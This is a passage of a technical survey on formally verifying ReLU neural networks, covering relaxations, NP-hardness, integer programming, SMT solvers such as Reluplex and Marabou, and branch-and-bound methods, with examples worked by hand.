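A verifier can also get past the barrier one neuron at a time. The triangle depends only on z, the weighted sum that enters the neuron, but a bound that uses the inputs separately can be tighter. In the small network, r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most x2 + 1, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 + 1 is never negative. Similarly, r2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2.

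*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea into a general relaxation. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the method searches for the useful ones and adds them as needed. On a standard set of image classifiers, its fast version verified more cases than any triangle-based method could. The barrier therefore applies to triangle-based methods, and a method can be tighter while still treating neurons one at a time.

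### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations describe a ReLU with a quadratic equation. Since r is always either 0 or z,

r(r − z) = 0.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used this equation in 2018 to turn verification into a quadratic optimisation problem. They relaxed the problem by replacing each product of two variables with a new variable and arranging the new variables in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of real products satisfies. This relaxation preserves some of the relations between neurons in the same layer.

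We can follow the reasoning by hand in the small network. Let d = r − z/2, so the equation becomes d² = z²/4. Adding up the two neurons gives

d1² + d2² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1.

If the squares of two numbers add up to at most 1, the numbers add up to at most √2. Therefore y = x1 + d1 + d2 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is looser than the joint inequality, but it still excludes y ≥ 2.5.

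Salman and colleagues point out that neither approach is always better, since the triangle can be tighter, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. They also did not see how to extend the semidefinite method to activation functions other than ReLU. The method's main computational burden is its matrix, which has about a million entries for a thousand neurons. SDP-CROWN (2025) avoids solving the full semidefinite problem. It derives a linear bound from the same principles, with one extra parameter per layer, and uses it in ordinary bound propagation.

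### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the ℓ∞ norm, then

|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ L·‖x − x0‖∞.

The small network has L = 2. Its output is 0 at the centre of the square, and every input in the square is within 1 of the centre, so y lies between −2 and 2. The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is loose.

Finding a good constant is the hard part. The quickest way is to multiply together the largest possible amplifications of the layers. In the small network, each of the two layers can double a change, so the product is 4 instead of 2, which allows y to reach 4. In a deep network, the product can become far too large. Tighter methods bound the slopes only within the input region, where some neurons are stable.

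Even these local methods can be much weaker than linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lip, which bounds the local Lipschitz constant. On their seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip on average proved robustness only for changes of up to 0.00008 per pixel, about one twentieth of CROWN's 0.00169. Another method, CLEVER, estimates the constant statistically. It scales to large networks but doesn't prove robustness, because the estimate can be too low.

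## Solving the problem exactly with SMT and integer programming

Bounds that enclose each neuron separately cannot prove that the small network stays below 2.5, however they are tuned. Exact methods avoid this limit by treating every unstable neuron as a choice between active and inactive. They rule out all combinations of choices or find one that contains a counterexample. Integer programming does this by solving optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines a solver for logical formulas with a solver for arithmetic. Both give exact answers, apart from rounding, but can take exponentially long.

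### NP-completeness

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if we can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. In verification, "yes" means a counterexample exists.

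Katz and colleagues published the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed with the result but found gaps in the proof. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the short proof. But inputs are real numbers, and they hadn't shown that a counterexample with reasonably few digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, linear programming can, in polynomial time, either find a counterexample with that pattern or show that there is none.

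The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one neuron per clause. For this clause the neuron is

ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C) = ReLU(B − A − C).

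It outputs 1 if A and C are false and B is true, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones.

The inputs can also be fractions, though, and these allow cheating. If every input is 0.5, each clause neuron computes ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0, so even a contradictory formula looks satisfied. The network therefore needs two more neurons per variable:

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) = |x − 0.5|.

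Between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. The corresponding part of the original proof failed because it accepted every input between 0 and 1.

For n variables, the output y is the sum of the terms |x − 0.5| minus the sum of the clause neurons. It can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So with the unsafe set y ≥ n/2, the property is violated exactly when the formula has a solution. For example, the eight different clauses that each contain the same three variables once have no solution together. Every assignment of true and false to the variables makes exactly one clause false, so y is 0.5 at every corner of the input cube and never reaches n/2 = 1.5.

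The SAT ReLU problems in the annual competition use the same idea. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer of at most 700 neurons. One output is at least 1 if all the clauses are true, and another is positive if any input is a fraction. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the problems can expose bugs in verifiers.

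Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when the network has only one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and constants can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. The extended version of their work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks whose hidden neurons are all ReLUs.

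### What hardness means for a trained network

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so it does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. If only k neurons are unstable in the input region, we need to solve at most 2ᵏ linear programs (1,024 for k = 10), however large the network is.

Verification time also depends on the number of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this to verify such networks by solving linear programs region by region. For a fixed number of inputs, the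 time grows polynomially with the number of neurons. They proved the same for two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. In both cases, the time is exponential in the number of inputs.

The number of linear regions grows faster in deeper networks. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons can have on the order of n^(kd) of them. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible general method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the depth can grow without limit, verification is NP-hard even with a single input.

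For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the worst-case formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. Tran and colleagues' exact method produced only 421 stars on one of these networks, so the formula is a poor predictor of how long a real problem will take.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights, which would destroy any exact numerical coincidences, is not a general remedy for hardness. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false. The gap in the network's output between these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and so does the total effect of the noise. At a standard deviation of about 0.0005, the noise is almost always too small to close the gap and change the verdict.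 So no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network with such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. Soltanalian notes that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### The mixed-integer encoding

To write a network as an integer program, we add a variable a for each unstable neuron, which must be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. A neuron r = ReLU(z) with pre-activation bounds l and u becomes four inequalities:

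r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

r ≤ u·a

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z gives r = z. If a = 0, the fourth becomes r ≤ 0, so r is 0. Stable neurons don't need such a variable. The program is called mixed because the inputs, z and r can be fractions.

In the small network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. To find the largest output, we maximise r1 + r2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, subject to

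r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ x1 + x2, r1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1), r1 ≤ 2·a1

r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ x1 − x2, r2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − a2), r2 ≤ 2·a2

A solver usually begins by dropping the requirement that a1 and a2 be whole numbers, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Adding the two upper limits on r1 then gives 2·r1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2, or

r1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1.

This is the chord from the triangle relaxation, so the linear program also allows y = 3. It reaches this value at the input (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0.75, which treats each neuron as three-quarters active.

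The solver restores the whole-number requirement one variable at a time. With a1 = 0, r1 is 0 and y is at most 2. With a1 = 1, the linear program still allows y = 3, so the solver also fixes a2, and the maximum is 2 whether a2 is 0 or 1. The exact maximum is therefore 2, which proves that y never reaches 2.5.

### Why tight bounds decide the solving time

Any valid l and u lead to the right answer, but they affect how long the solver takes. The table shows the effect of starting with looser bounds in the small network.

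| Bounds on z1 and z2 | Maximum of y with fractional a | Maximum of y with whole a |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −4 to 4 | 5 | 2 |
| −10 to 10 | 11 | 2 |

A solver can discard a group of cases as soon as the group's fractional maximum falls below 2.5. With the tight bounds, it can discard all cases with a1 = 0 at once. With bounds of −10 and 10, the fractional maximum for a1 = 0 is 6, so the solver must split that group too. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, loose bounds lead to many such extra splits. Tight bounds also show that some neurons are stable. These neurons don't need a binary variable, and each variable removed halves the worst-case number of cases.

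This probably explains much of the change in integer programming's reputation. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on eight simple ACAS Xu problems with a limit of four hours each. It solved three in about a second and ran out of time on every problem that needed case splits. Two years later, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake made integer programming much more competitive by spending more computation on the bounds before solving. They used interval arithmetic first and ran slower linear programs only for neurons that still looked unstable.

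α,β-CROWN follows the same principle today. On smaller networks, it computes tight bounds with α-CROWN and passes them to an integer-programming solver. The bounds have to be valid, however. If l or u leaves out a value that the neuron can take, the encoding removes real inputs from the problem, and the solver may report "holds" because it has lost the counterexample.

### Reluplex: simplex with ReLU repairs

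An ordinary SMT solver can express a ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0". Its logical part tries the alternatives, and its arithmetic part checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a solution. With n neurons, this can take 2ⁿ checks. Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks.

Reluplex waits as long as possible before deciding whether a ReLU is active or inactive. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value that satisfies the equations, then repairs out-of-bounds variables one after another. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move to correct it, the problem has no solution. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input z and output r as separate variables. It temporarily lets r differ from ReLU(z) and repairs these mismatches along with the out-of-bounds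 variables.

Here is one possible run on the small network with the unsafe set y ≥ 1.5:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | r1 | z2 | r2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | r1 should be 0 |
| Raise z1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | r2 should be 0.5 |
| Raise r2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | r1 should be 1.5 |
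| Raise r1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The run finds the counterexample (1, 0.5) without splitting any neuron into its active and inactive cases. If the unsafe set is y ≥ 2.5, there is no counterexample, so the repairs cannot all succeed. Reluplex splits a neuron once it has repaired that neuron five times, a number Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. After each split it tightens the bounds on other variables, which often makes more neurons stable. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

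Reluplex solved all eight simple problems, of which Gurobi had solved three, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Of four general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two problems each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute the general solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact fractions, which are much slower to compute with than rounded numbers. Reluplex used rounded numbers, so its answers were not fully guaranteed, although it regularly measured the accumulated error.

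The ten ACAS Xu properties took much longer. Proofs of property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network. Property 1 covers a larger input region, and its 41 proofs took an average of 2.7 hours each and more than 1.5 million splits in total. The solver timed out on property 1 for four other networks, and on property 7 for the only network tested. In 2017, these networks were about ten times larger than any previously verified this way. α,β-CROWN now completes most ACAS Xu proofs in a few seconds, though on much faster hardware.

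### Learning from conflicts

When a combination of neuron states is impossible, an SMT solver can record the part that caused the contradiction as a conflict clause. It can then skip other combinations that contain the same part.

Suppose the solver checks whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible in the small network. If the first neuron is inactive, y is at most 2, so the solver can record that this neuron must be active. If the two neurons were part of a larger network and the solver had already split ten unrelated neurons, then without this record it might have to derive the same contradiction again in each of their 1,024 combinations.

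Reluplex used conflicts mainly to undo several splits at once. If it had made eight nested splits and the contradiction did not depend on the last three, it could undo those three together. Its successor, Marabou, appeared in 2019, and version 2.0 in 2024. Marabou combines an SMT-style search with bounds from DeepPoly and now also learns conflict clauses.

Davis and Wu (2026) explain in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* how Marabou finds the cause of a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, if linear inequalities have no solution together, some weighted sum of them is obviously false. In the example, adding r1 ≤ 0 and r2 ≤ 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The contradiction does not depend on splits that are absent from the sum, so Marabou can leave them out of the clause. Such sums can also serve as proof certificates.

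α,β-CROWN writes its conflicts as linear inequalities on the variables a. For instance, y cannot reach 2.5 with the first neuron active and the second inactive, so it can add

a1 − a2 ≤ 0.

This excludes a1 = 1 with a2 = 0. It also excludes fractional combinations such as a1 = 0.8 with a2 = 0.3, so it can tighten the bounds when the solver has split neither neuron.

### NeuralSAT and the DPLL(T) loop

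NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is built around conflict learning. It uses DPLL(T), the standard design for SMT solvers, whose name combines the initials of four researchers with a T for "theory". In NeuralSAT, the theory is the behaviour of the network. The loop works roughly as follows:

1. Choose an unstable neuron and set it to active or inactive.
2. Use the conflict clauses to work out which other neurons this choice fixes.
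3. Compute bounds on the network under all the choices so far.
4. If the bounds exclude the unsafe set, record a new conflict clause and return to the most recent choice that contributed to it.
5. If the bounds do not exclude it, look for a counterexample among the remaining inputs, and go back to step 1 if there is none.

The property holds if the solver reaches a contradiction that does not depend on any choice.

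NeuralSAT differs from Reluplex mainly in step 3, where it checks each case with an enclosure of the network, computed on a graphics processor, and uses Gurobi for linear programs. It entered all 24 problem sets in the main track of the 2026 competition and came fourth, and its developers report that it needs no tuning for individual problems. This suggests that the logical search scales well when the bounds it uses can be computed quickly. Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, did not take part in the competition.

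### Reusing conflicts in related problems

People often run a verifier many times on the same network. To find the largest safe radius around an image, for example, they try one radius, then a larger or smaller one depending on the verdict. Most verifiers start from scratch each time.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to reuse conflict clauses in the next problem. This is sound if the new input region and unsafe set each lie inside the old ones, because an impossible combination cannot become possible under stricter conditions. The conflict we found for y ≥ 2.5 remains valid for y ≥ 2.7 or for half of the input square. It is not valid for y ≥ 1.5, since the input (0.9, −1) makes the first neuron inactive and gives y = 1.9.

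Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was to find the largest safe radius, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The method could reuse clauses from one radius only at smaller radii. The second task used problems that arose while training a network to certify a spacecraft docking controller. If Marabou could not solve a problem within a short time limit, the method cut the input region in half and reused the clauses in both halves.

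| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Speed-up | Solved without and with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 times | 160 and 185 of 1,000 |
| Splitting the input region | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 times | 489 and 491 of 491 |

The larger speed-up excludes 189 problems that Marabou solved without cutting the region, so the speed-up over the whole training run would be smaller. On the remaining 491, the old clauses ruled out a case or fixed a neuron fewer than twice per attempt on average. A single clause can evidently save a lot of work if it applies early in the search.

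The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to guarantee a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the method could reuse. For these images, the average set shrank only slightly, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search made faster progress after the first 20 seconds.

### Looking for conflicts before the search

Davis and Wu derive conflicts before the search reaches them. Their method sets each unstable neuron to active and then to inactive, and computes quick bounds each time. If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other. If one state forces a second neuron into a particular state, the method records that implication. A SAT solver, which handles purely logical formulas, then combines these facts and uses them to shorten conflict clauses found later.

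In the small network with the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, this settles the problem before any split. Setting either neuron to inactive leads to a contradiction, so both must be active. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

Davis and Wu added the method to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which already learned conflicts during the search. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved.

| Problem set | Verifier | Proved before | Proved with the method |
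|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 99 | 124 |
| Handwritten digits | Marabou | 102 | 137 |
| safeNLP | Marabou | 242 | 266 |
| CIFAR photos, three networks | α,β-CROWN | 274 | 279 |
| TinyImageNet photos | α,β-CROWN | 131 | 135 |

Marabou proved 19 percent more properties overall and α,β-CROWN about 2 percent more. But on safeNLP, Marabou found fewer violations, 575 instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, since the method changes the order in which the search visits the cases. α,β-CROWN lost no violations because it had found them all by attack before the search began. SuperSimple's plain gradient attack found more violations on safeNLP than either version of Marabou, so exact solvers also benefit from running an attack first.

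### When to use an exact encoding

Exact encodings work best when few neurons remain unstable after bound propagation, so the number of these neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. Even a small network can be too hard to verify if the region is large. The digit classifier in the radius experiment has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, yet Marabou determined the radius for fewer than a fifth of the images, even with reuse.

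Integer programming is also useful when we want to know the worst-case margin, not only whether the property holds. If we stop the solver early, its best bound on the margin is still valid, apart from rounding errors.

SMT solvers suit properties with a complicated logical structure, because they accept any combination of "and", "or" and "not". For example, a property might allow a strong left turn only if the intruder is on the right or the previous advisory was already a left turn. A verifier that accepts only a box and a list of linear inequalities has to solve a separate problem for each combination of conditions. An SMT solver can take the whole formula, and a conflict it learns under one condition may help with the others. Integer programs can also express such alternatives by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each.

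On large networks, an exact solver can still finish work that another method has started. Bright, which came seventh in the 2026 competition, splits the problem into parts, bounds them on a graphics processor, and under certain conditions passes a part to an integer-programming solver. By then the splits may have left only a few unstable neurons, making the part much easier to solve than the original problem.

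## Splitting into cases: branch and bound

Linear bounds are fast but often too loose to prove a property, and exact solvers can take too long. Branch and bound splits a problem into smaller ones until fast bounds can settle each of them. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) points out that many verifiers fit this scheme and differ mainly in how they split problems and compute bounds.

### The algorithm

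The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the whole problem. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin, the number that is positive when the output is safe.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the output is unsafe, stop and report "violated".
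4. If the output is safe, split the subproblem into two parts that together cover it, and add both to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds, because every input in the region belongs to a subproblem that the verifier has proved safe. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown". The lowest bound among the open subproblems is still a valid bound on the margin, and it is often tighter than the one the verifier started with.

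### Splitting on neurons

One way to split is to pick an unstable neuron and treat its active and inactive cases separately. We can try this on the small network y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5. The margin is 2.5 − y, so a subproblem is safe if the upper bound on y is below 2.5.

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| whole region | 3 | split on z1 |
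| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | proved |

When z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly z1, and only the second still needs its upper line, 0.5·z2 + 1. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. At the corner (1, 1) the bound is 3 but the network outputs only 2, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to split again.

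The search always ends for ReLU networks. Each split settles one unstable neuron, so a network that starts with n of them needs at most n splits along any branch. Once no unstable neurons remain, the network is affine and the split conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program gives the exact lowest margin. There are at most 2ⁿ of these final cases, and usually far fewer in practice, because the verifier discards many subproblems early and a split on one neuron often makes others stable.

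### Splitting on inputs

The verifier can instead cut the input region into smaller boxes. Here we halve the range of x1 and leave x2 between −1 and 1:

| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 | split |
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | proved |

A smaller box narrows the ranges of both pre-activations. If x1 is between 0 and 1, each pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, so the upper line is 2(z + 1)/3. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 4(x1 + 1)/3, which is at most 2.67.

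Both methods need five bounds here, but they differ on stricter properties. If the unsafe set is y ≥ 2.001, splitting on neurons still takes five bounds, since every case ends with a bound of exactly 2. Splitting on x1 takes eleven splits, because the last box next to the edge x1 = 1 has a bound of 4(1 + w)/(2 + w), where w is its width, and w has to shrink to about 0.001 before that bound falls below 2.001. If the unsafe set is y > 2, the property still holds, but splitting on inputs never proves it, because the bound in the corner (1, 1) stays slightly above 2 however small we make the boxes.

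Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photo gives 2³⁰⁷², and halving only a few pixels' ranges barely changes the bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that in large networks the inputs are only a small fraction of the places where a verifier could split. For image networks, splitting on neurons is therefore usually better.

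Input splits can follow any flat boundary, not just those aligned with the axes. Hjort and Rezine (2026) use such splits in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. In the small network, splitting the input region along x1 + x2 = 0 is the same as splitting on the first neuron.

### Using the split conditions in the bounds

After a neuron split, the remaining inputs no longer form a box. In the subproblem z1 ≤ 0, for example, they fill a triangle. Ordinary bound propagation can treat the neuron as inactive, but its final bound still comes from the worst point in the whole box, which may be a point where z1 is positive. A linear program can include the condition z1 ≤ 0 but takes longer to solve.

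*Beta-CROWN* solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on breaking the condition. If z1 ≤ 0, then −β·z1 is never negative, so

y ≤ y − β·z1.

Any upper bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore valid for the subproblem. Suppose we want the maximum of x1 + x2 over the box, given that x1 + x2 ≤ 0:

x1 + x2 ≤ (1 − β)(x1 + x2) ≤ 2·|1 − β|.

Without the multiplier, meaning β = 0, the bound is 2. With β = 1 it is 0, which is exact.

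In a deep network, backward substitution adds such a term whenever it reaches a neuron that the verifier has split. The term has the opposite sign for the condition z ≥ 0. The verifier tunes all the multipliers β and the slopes α of the lower lines together by gradient steps. It can stop at any time because every non-negative β gives a valid bound. If the bounds on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best α and β give the same result as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

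The multipliers also reveal impossible cases. Suppose x1 is between 0.5 and 1, and a subproblem requires both neurons to be inactive. This is impossible, since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 1. With the same β for both conditions, the upper bound on y becomes

0 − β(z1 + z2) = −2β·x1 ≤ −β.

This falls without limit as β grows, so the subproblem contains no inputs and the verifier can discard it. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is not complete.

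In 2021, the *Beta-CROWN* paper compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the results for the Base network. The numbers for the first two verifiers come from earlier papers, which used different hardware.

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of splits | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
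| Fast bounds without split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with better choice of neurons | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN made about 500 times as many splits as the verifier based on linear programs, in a tenth of the time. It also outperformed much tighter relaxations that do not split. For a digit classifier trained against attacks, a semidefinite method proved 43.4 percent of 200 test images robust and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5 percent in 21 seconds each on average.

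### Choosing which neuron to split

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the verifier chose the next neuron to split. A poor early choice wastes computation because the verifier may have to repeat the same work in both halves.

Ideally, a verifier would try every possible split, compute the bounds for both halves, and keep the best split. In integer programming, this is called full strong branching. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that networks have too many neurons for this, so verifiers use approximations. BaBSR, a common one, scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to make a shortlist, then simulates splitting each neuron on it and computes the actual bounds.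 FSB is the better choice of neurons in the table.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two levels of splits instead of one. This identifies neurons that help little by themselves but make the next split effective. Because simulations take time, the method uses them only for the first few splits, where a good choice matters most, and then switches to a faster rule.

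The score also rewards balance. In Marabou, if a split makes a other neurons stable in one half and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while one that settles five in each half scores 2.3. An unbalanced split leaves one half almost as hard as the original problem.

Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou with ten candidate neurons per decision and a 30-minute limit per problem. The table shows how many problems Marabou solved using each of two existing rules, with and without lookahead.

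| Problem set | Problems | BaBSR, before and after | Marabou's own rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties about activation patterns | 235 | 30 and 47 | 19 and 24 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 and 80 | 82 and 94 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 500 | 370 and 369 | 405 and 407 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 500 | 248 and 254 | 240 and 240 |

The increase from 30 to 47 depends heavily on the depth setting. When Davis and colleagues changed it from five to four or six, Marabou solved only 36. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. One took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, whereas a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

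In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved only two more problems across six image networks. On problems that needed splitting and had no counterexample, it was 15 to 24 percent faster on average, depending on the network. Extra effort on the first splits therefore seems worthwhile for hard problems, but it rarely lets a verifier solve problems it otherwise couldn't. *Learning to Split* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice of split.

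### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any counterexample. GCP-CROWN adds cuts to bound propagation and gives each one a multiplier, much as a split condition gets one. It can take its cuts from an integer-programming solver, but this becomes impractical for large networks.

BICCOS, a later method, derives cuts from the search itself. They are the conflict inequalities that α,β-CROWN writes with the variables a, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the verifier has proved a subproblem in which p neurons are active and certain others are inactive, it can add

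(sum of a over the active neurons) − (sum of a over the inactive neurons) ≤ p − 1.

For the small network with the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, the verifier proves that there is no counterexample where the first neuron is inactive. Here p is 0, so the cut is −a1 ≤ −1, which forces a1 to be 1. The cut removes real inputs such as (−1, 0), but the proof has already ruled them out as counterexamples.

A cut that involves fewer neurons rules out more cases. The method of Davis and Wu, which looks for conflicts before the search, also shortens BICCOS cuts. On one CIFAR-10 network, the method reduced the average number of subproblems from 9,096 to 2,652. On TinyImageNet the number rose slightly, but α,β-CROWN still proved more properties there.

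According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), BICCOS works on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that are too large for GCP-CROWN when its cuts come from an integer-programming solver.

### Clipping away the proved part of a region

A bound that fails to prove the property over a whole subproblem often proves it over part of the subproblem. In the small network, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. This is below 2.5 wherever x1 is below 0.5, so three quarters of the square are safe. The verifier only needs to examine the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, and the new bound there is 2.4, which completes the proof with two bounds and no splits.

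*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea throughout branch and bound. Computing the bound already produces the linear inequality that describes the unproved inputs. Neuron splits provide further inequalities, because a condition such as z ≥ 0 implies a linear condition on the inputs.

The faster of the two methods, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box. For each input, it sets all the other inputs to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input's new limit. The verifier can then recalculate the bounds on the hidden neurons from linear functions it has stored. In one example this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

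Complete clipping uses the inequalities directly to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. For a single inequality, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the points at which an input's coefficient changes sign. For several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy.

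Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on three problem sets that verifiers usually solve by splitting on inputs, all from the annual competition. The table gives the total number of subproblems in millions. In the middle column, the verifier clips after each split to fit the box to each half.

| Problem set | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 | 66.4 | 5.3 |
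| ACAS Xu | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Complete clipping can take longer than relaxed clipping even when it produces fewer subproblems, because it does more work on each one. For the networks in computer systems, it took 2,846 seconds in total, compared with 1,166 for relaxed clipping. It was faster only for the controllers, at 84 seconds compared with 98.

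On harder control problems, a proof may succeed only with complete clipping. One task was to prove that a network stabilises a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. It took about 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion with complete clipping. For a larger region, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours.

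Image networks benefit less. The next table shows the percentage of test images that each combination of methods proved robust. The upper limit excludes images for which no proof is possible, for instance because an attack succeeded.

| Network | β-CROWN | With solver cuts | With BICCOS cuts | With BICCOS cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
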